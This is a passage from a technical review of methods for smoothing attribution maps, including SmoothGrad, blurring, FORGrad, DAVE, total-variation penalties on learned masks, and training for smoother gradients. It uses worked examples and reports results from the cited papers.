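| DeepLIFT | .394 (.005) | .254 (.009) | .224 (.003) |
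| Grad-CAM | .293 (.097) | 1.133 (.130) | .181 (.041) |
| LRP | .394 (.005) | .282 (.019) | undefined |

The value of 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet50 is probably a misprint. It would make Grad-CAM's maps far rougher than the raw gradient and give a gap of .870, not the printed .130. A value of .133 fits the printed gap and would mean that Grad-CAM halves the expected frequency.

SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by 27% on the simple ReLU network, by 6% on ResNet50 and by less than 1% on the vision transformer. These results support Smilkov and colleagues on the simple network and Tadesse and colleagues on the transformer. SmoothGrad also has little to smooth in a network with softened activations. Guided backpropagation smooths the maps of the simple network but makes those of ResNet50 rougher, so a method that smooths one network's maps may not smooth another's.

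The proxy ignores position, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a network relies on a dog at the left of an image, and its gradient map is (6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0). A faulty method moves the whole patch onto a cat at the right, giving (0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6). Both maps have the same expected frequency, so the proxy is zero, although the squared distance between them is 144. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, and it may be one for measuring smoothness. When measuring faithfulness, however, a small value does not show that the map is accurate, although a large value does show that the method has changed it. The low values for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are therefore only weak evidence that these methods are faithful.

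### Blurring the finished map

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) tested a Gaussian blur on maps from Integrated Gradients and from gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. The blur replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores in a square K pixels wide, with a standard deviation of K/4 for the Gaussian weights.

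They put four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, explained the score for one class, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the matching photograph. Chance would give 25%. Before blurring, positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the matching photograph as inside it. On VGG11, an older convolutional network, wider blurs gave better results. With K = 257, Integrated Gradients located the matching photograph better than Grad-CAM did.

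Blurring probably helps because it lets positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the scores are (5, −3, 5, −3) on the right photograph and (4, −4, 4, −4) on another. The right photograph has 10 of the 18 units of positive score, or 56%. Averaging within each photograph gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0), which raises the right photograph's share to 100%. Taking absolute values before blurring would prevent the cancellation and leave each photograph with half, so it is better to keep the signs until after blurring.

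*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the paper, gives a related explanation. In a piecewise linear network, the scores from gradient times input add up to the output, apart from constant terms called biases. If each part of the network responds mainly to a small region, adding up the scores within that region gives roughly the region's contribution to the output.

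However, blurring gradient times input brought no systematic improvement on ResNet18, or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which centres the values passed between layers around zero. The researchers suggest that this centring makes the signs of the scores close to random and moves the evidence into the biases. The comparison of the two versions of VGG11 is good evidence that batch normalisation matters, but it does not directly test this explanation. Blurring still improved Integrated Gradients on ResNet18, possibly because the method's scores add up to the full change in output from the baseline, including any effect of the biases.

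The extended version also measures whether blurred maps do well on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table shows the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the grid test, for images 448 pixels wide.

| Map | Network | No blur | K = 33 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
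| Gradient times input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The results depend heavily on K and fall again at the widest blur, although Rao and colleagues say that blurring doesn't require choosing settings. Agreement with Grad-CAM is also a doubtful goal. In another test, Rao and colleagues cut the network's connections so that only one photograph in the grid could affect the class score. Grad-CAM often also highlighted a second photograph of the same class, even though it had no influence. The unblurred gradient methods were almost perfect on this test, and blurring made them slightly worse by spreading scores across the border between photographs.

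They also compared blurring with averaging over noisy copies. Blurring with K = 129 located the right photograph better, except for gradient times input on ResNet18. For averaging, they used the best noise level between 1% and 30% but only 15 copies, far fewer than the 50 beyond which Smilkov and colleagues saw little change.

The grid test suits coarse maps because each photograph is 224 pixels wide and the test ignores where the scores fall within it. A blur with K = 129 has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, which reduces an isolated score of 6 to about 0.001. Blurring this much may be a good way to find out which animal a network relied on, but it would erase the evidence for a hairline fracture.

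### Filtering the gradient with FORGrad

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) filter the gradient before an attribution method uses it. Their method, FORGrad, splits the gradient into waves across the image, removes those above a cut-off frequency, and recombines the rest. On images 224 pixels wide, a cut-off of 224 leaves the gradient unchanged. In one of their examples, a cut-off of 10 gave clear patches on the object, but a cut-off of 5 made the map too diffuse to be useful.

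They choose the cut-off separately for each network and method, using 1,280 images to find the value with the highest faithfulness score. They measure faithfulness with two tests. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. Deletion removes pixels in the same order. The faithfulness score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so it is high if the top-scoring pixels quickly raise the probability when added and quickly lower it when removed.

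The table shows results for ResNet50 on another 1,280 images. μFidelity removes random sets of pixels and measures how well the drop in output correlates with those pixels' scores. Instability is how much the map changes when noise is added to the image, so lower is better. VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

| Method | Faithfulness | μFidelity | Instability |
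|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.28 → 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.003 → 0.005 |
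| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

SmoothGrad gained the most faithfulness from filtering, which suggests that averaging had left rapid variation for the filter to remove. Filtering was also much faster than averaging. The filtered input gradient scored 0.28 and took 0.89 seconds for 100 images, while unfiltered SmoothGrad scored 0.23 and took 46.6 seconds. RISE, which hides random parts of the image instead of using gradients, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds.

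The gains may not mean that the filtered maps are more accurate. Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise the same faithfulness score they then reported, although on different images, and such scores can rise for other reasons. μFidelity hardly changed. They attribute this to a bias against smooth maps, because meaningless maps scored 0.31 when made of scattered pixels but only 0.14 when made of one smooth blob. This bias makes μFidelity a poor test of smoothing, but it doesn't show that the filtered maps are better.

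They also have evidence that max-pooling contributes to the rapid variation. Many convolutional networks use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. Backpropagation then sends the block's whole gradient to that one value. A gradient of 4 for a block of four values becomes (4, 0, 0, 0), whereas average-pooling would give (1, 1, 1, 1). The uneven gradients from max-pooling produce a checkerboard pattern. The researchers also found this pattern in an untrained network, so it was not learned from the data. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling greatly reduced it.

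In another test, they used the gradient to predict how small changes to an image would affect the output. Filtered gradients did almost as well as the original and much better than shuffled gradients or zeros, so the researchers conclude that the high frequencies carry no useful information. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because if a change to the image consists only of frequencies the filter removed, the filtered gradient predicts no effect even if the output changes a lot. This can happen with the earlier model 103x₁ − 97x₂.

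A filter with a sharp cut-off can also create scores that are not in the original map. Suppose a row of six pixels has the map (6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the filter keeps only the constant part and the slowest wave. The result is (3, 2, 0, −1, 0, 2). The fourth pixel now seems to count against the prediction, although the model doesn't use it. The sixth gets a score of 2 because the Fourier transform treats the row as a loop. Adding a border of zeros before filtering and removing it afterwards reduces this effect of one edge on the other. A Gaussian blur avoids the negative scores.

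Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering finished maps also improved the scores, but less than filtering the gradient. For signed SmoothGrad maps, the order makes no difference, because filtering every gradient and then averaging gives the same result as filtering the average. The order does matter if the method later takes absolute values or multiplies by the image. For example, with a gradient of (0, 6, 0) and pixel values of (1, 0, 1), multiplying first gives (0, 0, 0), which filtering doesn't change. Filtering first gives (1.5, 3, 1.5), and multiplying then gives (1.5, 0, 1.5). This final map isn't smooth, because multiplication has brought back the detail of the image. Smoothness should therefore be measured on the finished map, not the filtered gradient.

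### Vision transformers and DAVE

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, benefit less from averaging and filtering than convolutional networks do. SmoothGrad barely changed the expected frequency of their maps, and FORGrad's gains were smaller than for convolutional networks. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that transformers have smoother gradients because they lack max-pooling.

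But Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, describe grid-like artefacts in transformer maps. These patterns come from the patches and change little from one input to the next. SmoothGrad cannot remove them because all its noisy copies share them. DAVE, their method for vision transformers, addresses them in three steps.

**Dropping part of the gradient.** Each layer of a transformer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so the gradient has one part for the weights and another for how the weights change. DAVE keeps only the first part. In a layer with a single input x and the weight 2 + 0.01·sin(1000x), the weight stays within 0.01 of 2, but the part DAVE drops can move the gradient anywhere from about −8 to 12 near x = 1.

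DAVE rotates the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, computes a map for each rotation, rotates the maps back, and averages them. The object's scores return to the same place each time, but the patch grid ends up in different places, so averaging smooths it out. For a simpler example that uses a shift instead of a rotation, suppose the grid adds (3, 0, 3, 0) to every map. Shifting the image by one pixel and then shifting the map back moves this pattern to (0, 3, 0, 3), and the average of the two is a flat (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Averaging over noise alone would leave the pattern at (3, 0, 3, 0).

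DAVE also adds Gaussian noise to each rotated copy, as SmoothGrad does. It averages over 50 copies in total and multiplies the result by the image. It does not blur the finished map.

The researchers tested DAVE on grids of photographs and report the following percentages for four transformers.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
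| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 30.18 | 31.48 | 33.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 | 36.11 | 31.68 | 36.98 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

SmoothGrad was at most 1.6 points better than gradient times input and slightly worse on two of the transformers, which fits its tiny effect on expected frequency. DAVE also beat the best methods designed for transformers, by 1.4 to 11.9 points. On a second test, which measures how much of the attribution falls within a box around the object, DAVE came first on three of the four transformers.

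Wróbel and colleagues did not measure smoothness, so these results show that DAVE finds objects well but not whether neighbouring pixels get similar scores. DAVE also leaves out part of the gradient, so it does not describe how the output responds to very small changes. The researchers say this is deliberate, because they want to explain what the network does to an image rather than how sensitive the network is.

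### Choosing and reporting the settings

For a convolutional network, starting with a light filter on the signed gradient takes the least compute. If nearly identical images still get different maps, the user can also average over noisy copies and apply the filter once at the end. For a vision transformer, it makes sense to check for a grid pattern first, since adding more noisy copies will not remove it.

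The width of the filter should depend on the size of the evidence. For marks about 5 pixels wide, a blur with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 pixels is wide enough. FORGrad's best cut-off varied between networks and methods, so a setting from another paper is only a starting point.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a study should report the distribution of any perturbations, because the scores have meaning only relative to such choices. For SmoothGrad, the report should give σ as a share of the brightness range, the number of copies, and whether the program squared the gradients or cut off out-of-range values. For a filter, it should give the type, the width in pixels or the cut-off, and the image size. It should also state whether the program filtered before or after removing the signs, and which images and score the researchers used to choose the setting.

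## Penalising differences between neighbours when learning a mask

Mask methods hide parts of an input, observe how the model's output changes, and search for the smallest part that matters. The result is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, which serves as the attribution map. Most of these methods penalise differences between neighbouring values, less for readability than because the search otherwise tends to find artificial patterns that change the output but reveal little about how the model handled the original input. The penalty should therefore make the map more faithful, whereas smoothing a gradient makes it less faithful.

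### The objective and its penalties

A mask value of 1 keeps a pixel. A value of 0 replaces it with a fill, such as grey, noise or a blurred copy of the image:

masked input = m × x + (1 − m) × fill

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes two versions of the search. In the preservation game, the search is for the smallest part of the image that keeps the class score high, and in the deletion game it is for the smallest part whose removal makes the score collapse. The answers can differ a lot. In an example from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017), part of one seal's face was enough for a network to recognise "seal", but destroying the prediction required removing a much larger region.

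For the preservation game, the program minimises

−f(masked input) + λ₁ Σ mᵤ + λ₂ × total variation of m

where f is the class score and mᵤ is the mask's value at pixel u. The first term rewards masks that keep the score high. The size penalty, with weight λ₁, makes every visible pixel cost something, since otherwise the best mask would often be the whole image. The total-variation penalty, with weight λ₂, makes every jump between neighbours cost something. The deletion game reverses the sign of f and penalises the number of hidden pixels instead.

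Suppose both weights are 0.05 and the image is a row of six pixels. The masks (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) each keep three pixels, so both have a size penalty of 0.15. Their total variations are 2 and 5, which add penalties of 0.10 and 0.25. The scattered mask therefore has the better objective only if its class score is more than 0.15 higher than the compact mask's.

Papers use the name "total variation" for different formulas. Fong and Vedaldi usually cube the differences, while Dabkowski and Gal square them, as the smoothness loss does. Both versions favour masks with blurred edges.

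### Why an unrestricted mask can mislead

The earlier model 103x₁ − 97x₂ outputs 3 when both pixels have a brightness of 0.5. Blacking out only the second pixel raises the output to 51.5, and blacking out only the first lowers it to −48.5. If the mask must treat the two neighbours alike, the output stays between 0 and 3. The model does produce the extreme outputs, but they come from a contrast that the mask created.

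Image networks have similar weaknesses. An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies because of a change too slight for people to notice. A free mask can have much the same effect, and is then useless as an explanation. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask produced structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it produced sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole in the picture. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask whose effect on a photograph of a tabby cat is almost invisible, yet the network no longer recognises the cat.

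Fong and Vedaldi argue that the meaning of an explanation depends on the changes used to test the model. They want these changes to resemble natural ones, and a mask with a simple, regular shape is less likely to contain an adversarial pattern. Besides penalising differences between neighbours, they learn the mask on a coarse grid of 28 × 28 values, enlarge and blur it, and shift it randomly by a few pixels during the search. They also prefer to fill the masked area with a blurred version of the image, because grey or noise can create sharp contrasts.

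To check the results, they simplified their learned masks by blurring them and rounding each value to 0 or 1, then applied them to 5,000 photographs with all three fills. The class scores still dropped quickly, which would be unlikely if the masks had depended on fine patterns. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the coarse grid and the random shifts.

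Even a perfectly smooth mask can change an image in a misleading way. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a network may mistake a green fill for grass and so raise its score for animals often photographed on grass.

### Replacing or reducing the penalty

Searching for a mask separately for each image can produce an adversarial pattern tailored to that image, so the search needs a strong penalty. Dabkowski and Gal found that the resulting masks were blurry and imprecise, and instead trained a second network on 250,000 images to produce a mask for any image in one step. Adversarial patterns are harder to learn for a network that has to work on every image, though they acknowledge that it still could learn them. Their masks were sharper, but they kept the total-variation penalty in the training objective. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, from 2025, also trains a network to produce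 masks and keeps the penalty. In its example pictures, heavy weights on size and total variation reduced the mask to a small patch, while lighter weights let it grow to cover a whole dog, but the paper does not measure this effect.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object to adding together the class score, the mask's area and a measure of its irregularity. These terms have no common unit, so masks made with different weights are hard to compare. They instead fix the area, for example at 10% of the image, and search only among smooth masks.

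They build these masks with an operation called max-convolution. It places a small hill of height 1 over each selected pixel and takes the highest value at each position, which turns (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). The selected pixel stays fully visible, and the mask can never change more steeply than the side of the hill. Ordinary blurring would give something like (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), so no pixel would stay fully visible.

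Repeating the search for several mask areas shows the order in which the evidence matters. Fong and colleagues call the smallest mask that reaches a chosen score an extremal perturbation. They say their approach removes all tunable settings from the optimisation, but someone still has to choose the width of the hill, which determines the finest detail a mask can show. This width is in pixels, so a user can at least compare it with the size of the expected evidence.

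### Completeness and soundness

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, tested what the penalty and the coarse grid contribute. If a mask can make a network say "cat" by keeping part of a cat photograph, that is convincing only if the same method cannot make it say "frog" from the same photograph. They therefore compute a mask for every label and compare two quantities:

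- p, the model's probability for the label on the whole image;
- q, the average probability as the mask's pixels appear on a grey background, highest values first.

Completeness is q/p and soundness is p/q, both capped at 1, with small thresholds so that tiny probabilities don't dominate. Completeness is low if the mask fails to support a label to which the model assigns high probability. Soundness is low if the mask makes a label more probable than the model originally rated it. The reported score is the average over images of each image's lowest value across the labels.

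In one photograph, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a total-variation weight of 0.001, the mask for "desktop computer" reached an average of 0.29, so its soundness was below one half. Raising the weight to 0.01 lowered this average to 0.15 and increased its soundness to about 0.9, while the completeness of the "desk" mask fell only from 1 to 0.97.

The table gives results for 1,000 images from Imagenette. The standard version learns the mask at a quarter of the image's width and height, enlarges it, uses a total-variation weight of 0.01, and fills hidden areas with other photographs during the search.

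| Version | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Total-variation weight of 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Mask learned at full size | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Grey fill during the search | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Weakening the penalty or learning the mask at full size lowers soundness a lot and raises completeness very little. The choice of fill also matters. Soundness means little by itself, since a random map scores 0.69. A method can also score well by returning the same mask for every label, as one of the older methods in the comparison did.

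The penalty can lower completeness by more than this table shows. On ImageNet, with ResNet18 and the two most likely labels, masks learned at full size without the penalty had a completeness of 0.97 but a soundness of only 0.19. A coarse grid alone changed these to 0.87 and 0.38. The penalty alone, with a weight of 0.01, changed them to 0.76 and 0.70, and using both gave 0.71 and 0.75. The penalty changed both scores more than the coarse grid did, and adding the grid to the penalty changed them little further.

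These results support the argument that smoothness protects faithfulness, because the penalty blocks many false explanations. Some of the lost completeness may be welcome, if it came from artificial patterns. But the penalty doesn't block all false explanations. For a photograph of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, yet a mask learned with the penalty raised the average probability of "frog" to 0.71.

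Soundness can also be low when nothing is wrong. Suppose a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, and the model gives nearly all its probability to "elephant". A mask that keeps only the zebra will correctly make "zebra" likely, but this lowers the soundness score. Gupta and colleagues restrict their definitions to images with a single label and leave other cases for later work.

They also prove a theorem about linear models that does not depend on images. Suppose six features contribute (3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1) to an output, and a positive total means "yes". The total is 6, but a mask without a smoothness requirement could keep only the three negative features and give a "no". Requiring the mask to keep at least two neighbouring features, with no gaps, prevents this because every such run has a positive total. This rule fails if the contributions are (3, 3, 3, −1, −1, −1), so they first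 shuffle the features into a random order. The rule then works with high probability for runs that are long enough. In a photograph, the evidence against a label may well be concentrated in one area, for instance in a second object, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that smooth masks over photographs are sound.

### When the evidence is finer than the mask

A smooth mask has to keep or hide neighbouring details together. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, give the example of a child playing a harp. A smooth mask over the harp also shows parts of the child, so a user cannot tell from it whether the network needed the child. Fong and Vedaldi had noticed a related problem in 2017, when their masks worked poorly for very small objects. They blamed this on the size and total-variation penalties.

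Kolek and colleagues' method, ShearletX, breaks the image into shearlets, which are building blocks with a position, a size and a direction. It applies the mask to these shearlets and keeps as few of them as possible. It can keep the strings of the harp while removing a texture in the same place. ShearletX has no smoothness penalty. It relies instead on the fact that weakening an image's shearlets cannot create a new edge, which Kolek and colleagues prove for idealised images with unlimited resolution.

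To test this on real images, they calculated a hallucination score for each explanation, which is the number of edges that were not in the original image divided by the number of edges in the original. In one example, an unrestricted pixel mask for a photograph of a barn produced an artificial barn. Over 500 ImageNet photographs, unrestricted masks had extremely high scores and smooth masks scored almost zero. ShearletX scored slightly higher than smooth masks but far lower than unrestricted ones. It also kept more of the class probability for the amount of image information it showed.

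The penalty is therefore not the only protection against artificial patterns. However, ShearletX takes about five times as long as smooth masks and outputs an edited picture rather than a score for each pixel. The hallucination score also counts only edges, so it would not detect a misleading change in colour or shading.

### Neighbouring words and time steps

For text, the same penalty favours phrases over scattered words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. One selects words from a beer review, and the other predicts the rating from those words alone. With z = 1 for a selected word and 0 otherwise, the selection costs

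λ₁ × number of selected words + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

They mostly set λ₂ to twice λ₁. A phrase in the middle of a review creates one jump in the mask where it starts and another where it ends, so each phrase adds 4λ₁ to the penalty, plus λ₁ for each word. An isolated word therefore adds 5λ₁, while extending an existing phrase by one word adds only λ₁.

This causes trouble if a prediction depends on two distant words. In "not, despite its fame, good", three words separate "not" from "good". The penalty is 10λ₁ for selecting only those two words but 9λ₁ for selecting all five, so it favours including "despite its fame" even if the model ignores that phrase. With five words in between, selecting only the two gives the lower penalty, at 10λ₁ against 11λ₁. But selecting "not" then adds 5λ₁ to the penalty, which its benefit has to outweigh, and a stronger penalty could remove it and leave only "good".

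For the appearance of the beer, 96% of the words the method selected came from sentences that people had marked as relevant, compared with 81% for a model that used attention weights. For smell, the figures were 95% and 88%. These results are strong, but the test favours the penalty because neighbouring words usually belong to the same sentence. It also doesn't show that the model needed every word in a phrase. However, the second network sees only the selected words, which is not true when a mask is made for an existing model.

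*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask. Its smoothness penalty adds up the absolute changes in the mask from one time step to the next, separately for each measured quantity, so it does not push blood pressure and temperature towards similar scores. The penalty is optional, for when the user expects or prefers slow changes.

In one test, the output depended on five consecutive time steps out of 50. Dynamask scored 0.68 for finding the relevant entries, while the four other methods scored 0.14 to 0.16. The score averages over all thresholds for calling an entry relevant, which favours masks with values close to 0 or 1, and Dynamask produces such masks by design. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the smoothness penalty helped. The objective that the Dynamask paper gives for its hospital data omits this penalty.

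A one-step spike is difficult to highlight because the penalty on its jumps is as large as for a block of 20 time steps, but only one step's evidence supports them. Dynamask also highlights a fixed share of the recording. If that share is 10% of 50 steps and the model uses only one step, the mask has to include four more, and the penalty is lower when they are beside the spike. A reader would then see an event five steps long. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest reducing this problem by searching for the smallest share that still reproduces the prediction.

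*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) learns a mask over time and frequency and penalises total variation in both directions. For wavelets, whose coefficients do not form a regular grid, it smooths only over time. *CoLaX* (2026) scores whole segments and replaces a removed segment with a straight line across the gap, because filling the gap with zeros in a signal near 5 would create two artificial jumps. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) addresses false explanations in a different way, by learning masks of subsequences that must be both necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

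### Setting the penalty's strength

The right weights depend on the image's resolution. A sharp-edged square patch 20 pixels wide has a size of 400 and a total variation of 80. At twice the resolution, these become 1,600 and 160. Keeping the same balance with the class score then requires dividing the size weight by four and the total-variation weight by two.

A user can sensibly choose the weight by trying several values, each ten times the last, on images set aside for this. For each value, the user learns masks for the predicted label and a few wrong ones, then picks the smallest weight that makes the wrong labels hard to support. On small CIFAR-10 images, Gupta and colleagues found that a weight of 0.001 hardly changed soundness, while 0.01 and 0.1 raised it considerably but reduced completeness, more so at 0.1.

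The penalty is probably too weak if:

- the mask contains isolated dots, swirls or hard lines in empty areas;
- its effect on the output disappears after a shift of a few pixels, a light blur or a change of fill;
- the program easily finds a mask for a label that has nothing to do with the image.

It is probably too strong if:

- masks for very different images have nearly the same rounded shape;
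- the mask has to show much more than the object to keep the score high;
- small objects vanish, or separate pieces of evidence merge into one region.

If no weight avoids both sets of problems, the evidence may be too fine for a smooth pixel mask. Dividing the image into regions, or using a method such as ShearletX, may work better than adjusting the weight further. For text and recordings, it is useful to delete the words or time steps that only fill a gap in the mask and see whether the output changes. If it stays the same, they are in the mask because of the penalty and should not count as evidence.

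## Training the model so that its gradients are smoother

Filtering and averaging smooth the map without changing the model. Someone who controls training can instead train the model to have a smooth gradient, then show that gradient unaltered as the map. This map is perfectly faithful on the gradient measure, but it explains a different model from the one that ordinary training would have produced. An auditor who must explain why a bank's existing model rejected an applicant therefore can't use this approach, because a map of a retrained model is not evidence about the original model's decision.

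Training can sometimes make a model's gradient smoother without reducing its accuracy. In the earlier example with two equally bright pixels, the models 6x₂, 3x₁ + 3x₂ and 103x₁ − 97x₂ fitted the training photographs equally well. The total variations of their gradients are 6, 0 and 200, so a penalty on total variation would lead training to 3x₁ + 3x₂. Retraining 103x₁ − 97x₂ with this penalty would remove its sensitivity to invisible changes, which smoothing its map would only hide.

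If the pixels do differ and the correct answer is 6x₂, the smooth model 3x₁ + 3x₂ makes mistakes. For pixel values of (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5), the correct outputs are 1.8 and 3, but the smooth model gives 2.4 for both. Smoothing the model therefore makes it less accurate here, whereas smoothing only the map would have made the map less faithful.

### Softened activation functions

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

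softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The slope of softplus with β = 0.9 rises gradually, from 0.1 at x = −2.4 to 0.9 at x = 2.4. Larger values of β bring softplus closer to ReLU.

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so neighbouring units often receive similar values. Suppose four neighbouring units receive 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and the output is the sum of their activations. With ReLU, the gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0), because small differences between their inputs switch units on or off. With softplus at β = 0.9, it is about (0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48).

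In a simple convolutional network trained on Imagenette, softplus with β = 0.9 lowered the expected frequency (the average spatial frequency) of the raw gradient from .390 to .202, in the same units as the earlier table. This is smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, which had an expected frequency of .286. The researchers rank the scores before measuring frequency, so shrinking the differences between neighbours, as in the example with four units, would not alone have lowered the result, and the pattern of high and low scores must have changed too.

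For a network trained with softplus, the explanation gap is zero by definition because the map is the network's own gradient. This does not mean that softplus and ReLU networks have similar gradients. β-smoothing instead puts softplus into a finished ReLU network only to compute the explanation. The predictions still come from the ReLU network, so the map describes a surrogate and the gap is no longer zero.

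It is hard to judge from these experiments how much accuracy a network loses when its gradients are made smoother. ReLU networks learned faster, partly because standard weight initialization suits them better. To compare networks at similar performance, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy reached 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. These caps are low; an ordinary network in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reached 96.3% on Imagenette.

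The researchers trained without the caps for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data), until progress levelled off. In these runs, softer activations led to lower validation accuracy. Sharper activations still made the gradient maps vary more rapidly, but the trend was less clear. The halving of expected frequency may therefore not carry over fully to a network trained to a useful standard.

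Batch normalisation generally made the maps much rougher, while depth and noise added to the training images had little effect. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, the expected frequency was .239 with ReLU and .248 with GELU. The difference is small, but the theory predicts a lower frequency for GELU because it is a smoother function. The theory also assumes that neighbouring inputs are highly correlated, so it does not predict smoother maps for tables with unrelated columns.

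### Why low curvature makes maps robust but not smooth

Softening an activation function lowers the network's curvature, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the input changes. The Hessian describes this curvature. It is a table of second derivatives that shows how each entry of the gradient responds to each feature. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* gives a bound for inputs within a distance δ of the original:

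largest change in the gradient ≤ δ × largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian

For the earlier model x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Moving the input by 0.01 can therefore change the gradient by at most 0.01. For example, moving from (2, 5) to (2.01, 5) changes the gradient from (5, 2) to (5, 2.01).

The bound treats the Hessian as approximately constant near the input. This approximation fails badly at the kinks of a ReLU network. The class score has zero curvature inside each linear piece, so the bound on the gradient's change is zero, but the gradient can jump at the boundary of the piece.

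*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* analyses one-layer models of the form f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a list of weights and H is an activation function. The gradient is H′(w·x) times w. Changing the input, or lowering the curvature by making H smoother, can therefore rescale the whole map, but the ratios between the scores always match the ratios between the weights.

Take w = (0, 6, 0) and two images whose middle pixels are 0.01 and −0.01:

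| Activation | Map at 0.01 | Map at −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 0.9 | (0, 3.08, 0) | (0, 2.92, 0) |

Softplus makes the map far more robust, but the middle pixel still has the entire score. Low curvature can make the map smoother when the speckle comes from neighbouring units switching on and off, as in the example with four units, but not when the weights themselves differ between neighbours.

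*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* also turns the bound into a training method that adds the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to the training loss as a penalty. A ReLU network's class scores have no curvature within each linear piece, so the method uses the Hessian of the training loss instead. It approximates this Hessian from the gradients of the class scores and the predicted probabilities. The approximation captures the curvature that comes from turning scores into probabilities, but not the jumps in the gradient where the linear pieces meet.

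The researchers tested the method on 500 CIFAR-10 images with attacks that change the map but not the predicted class. On nearly all measures, the penalty made maps much more robust than ordinary training did. Its results were comparable to those of adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images. A competing penalty on Integrated Gradients gave the most robust maps, but it made training much slower and the network much less accurate. None of these tests compared the scores of neighbouring pixels.

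### Penalising differences between neighbouring scores

To make neighbouring scores similar, the training loss can include a penalty on their differences, as Smilkov and colleagues suggested in 2017. Erion and colleagues call a penalty of this kind an attribution prior:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty on the attribution maps

For images, the penalty is the total variation of each map after dividing it by the standard deviation of its scores. Without this division, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every score. With it, the alternating map (6, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0) has a total variation of 10 and the block (6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0) has a total variation of 2, at any scale.

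They apply the penalty to expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses training images as baselines instead of one fixed image. At each training step, the program picks a random training image x′ and a random point on the straight line from x′ to the input x, then multiplies the gradient at that point by x − x′. A single sample gives a crude estimate, but the errors average out over many steps, so one baseline per image was enough in their experiments.

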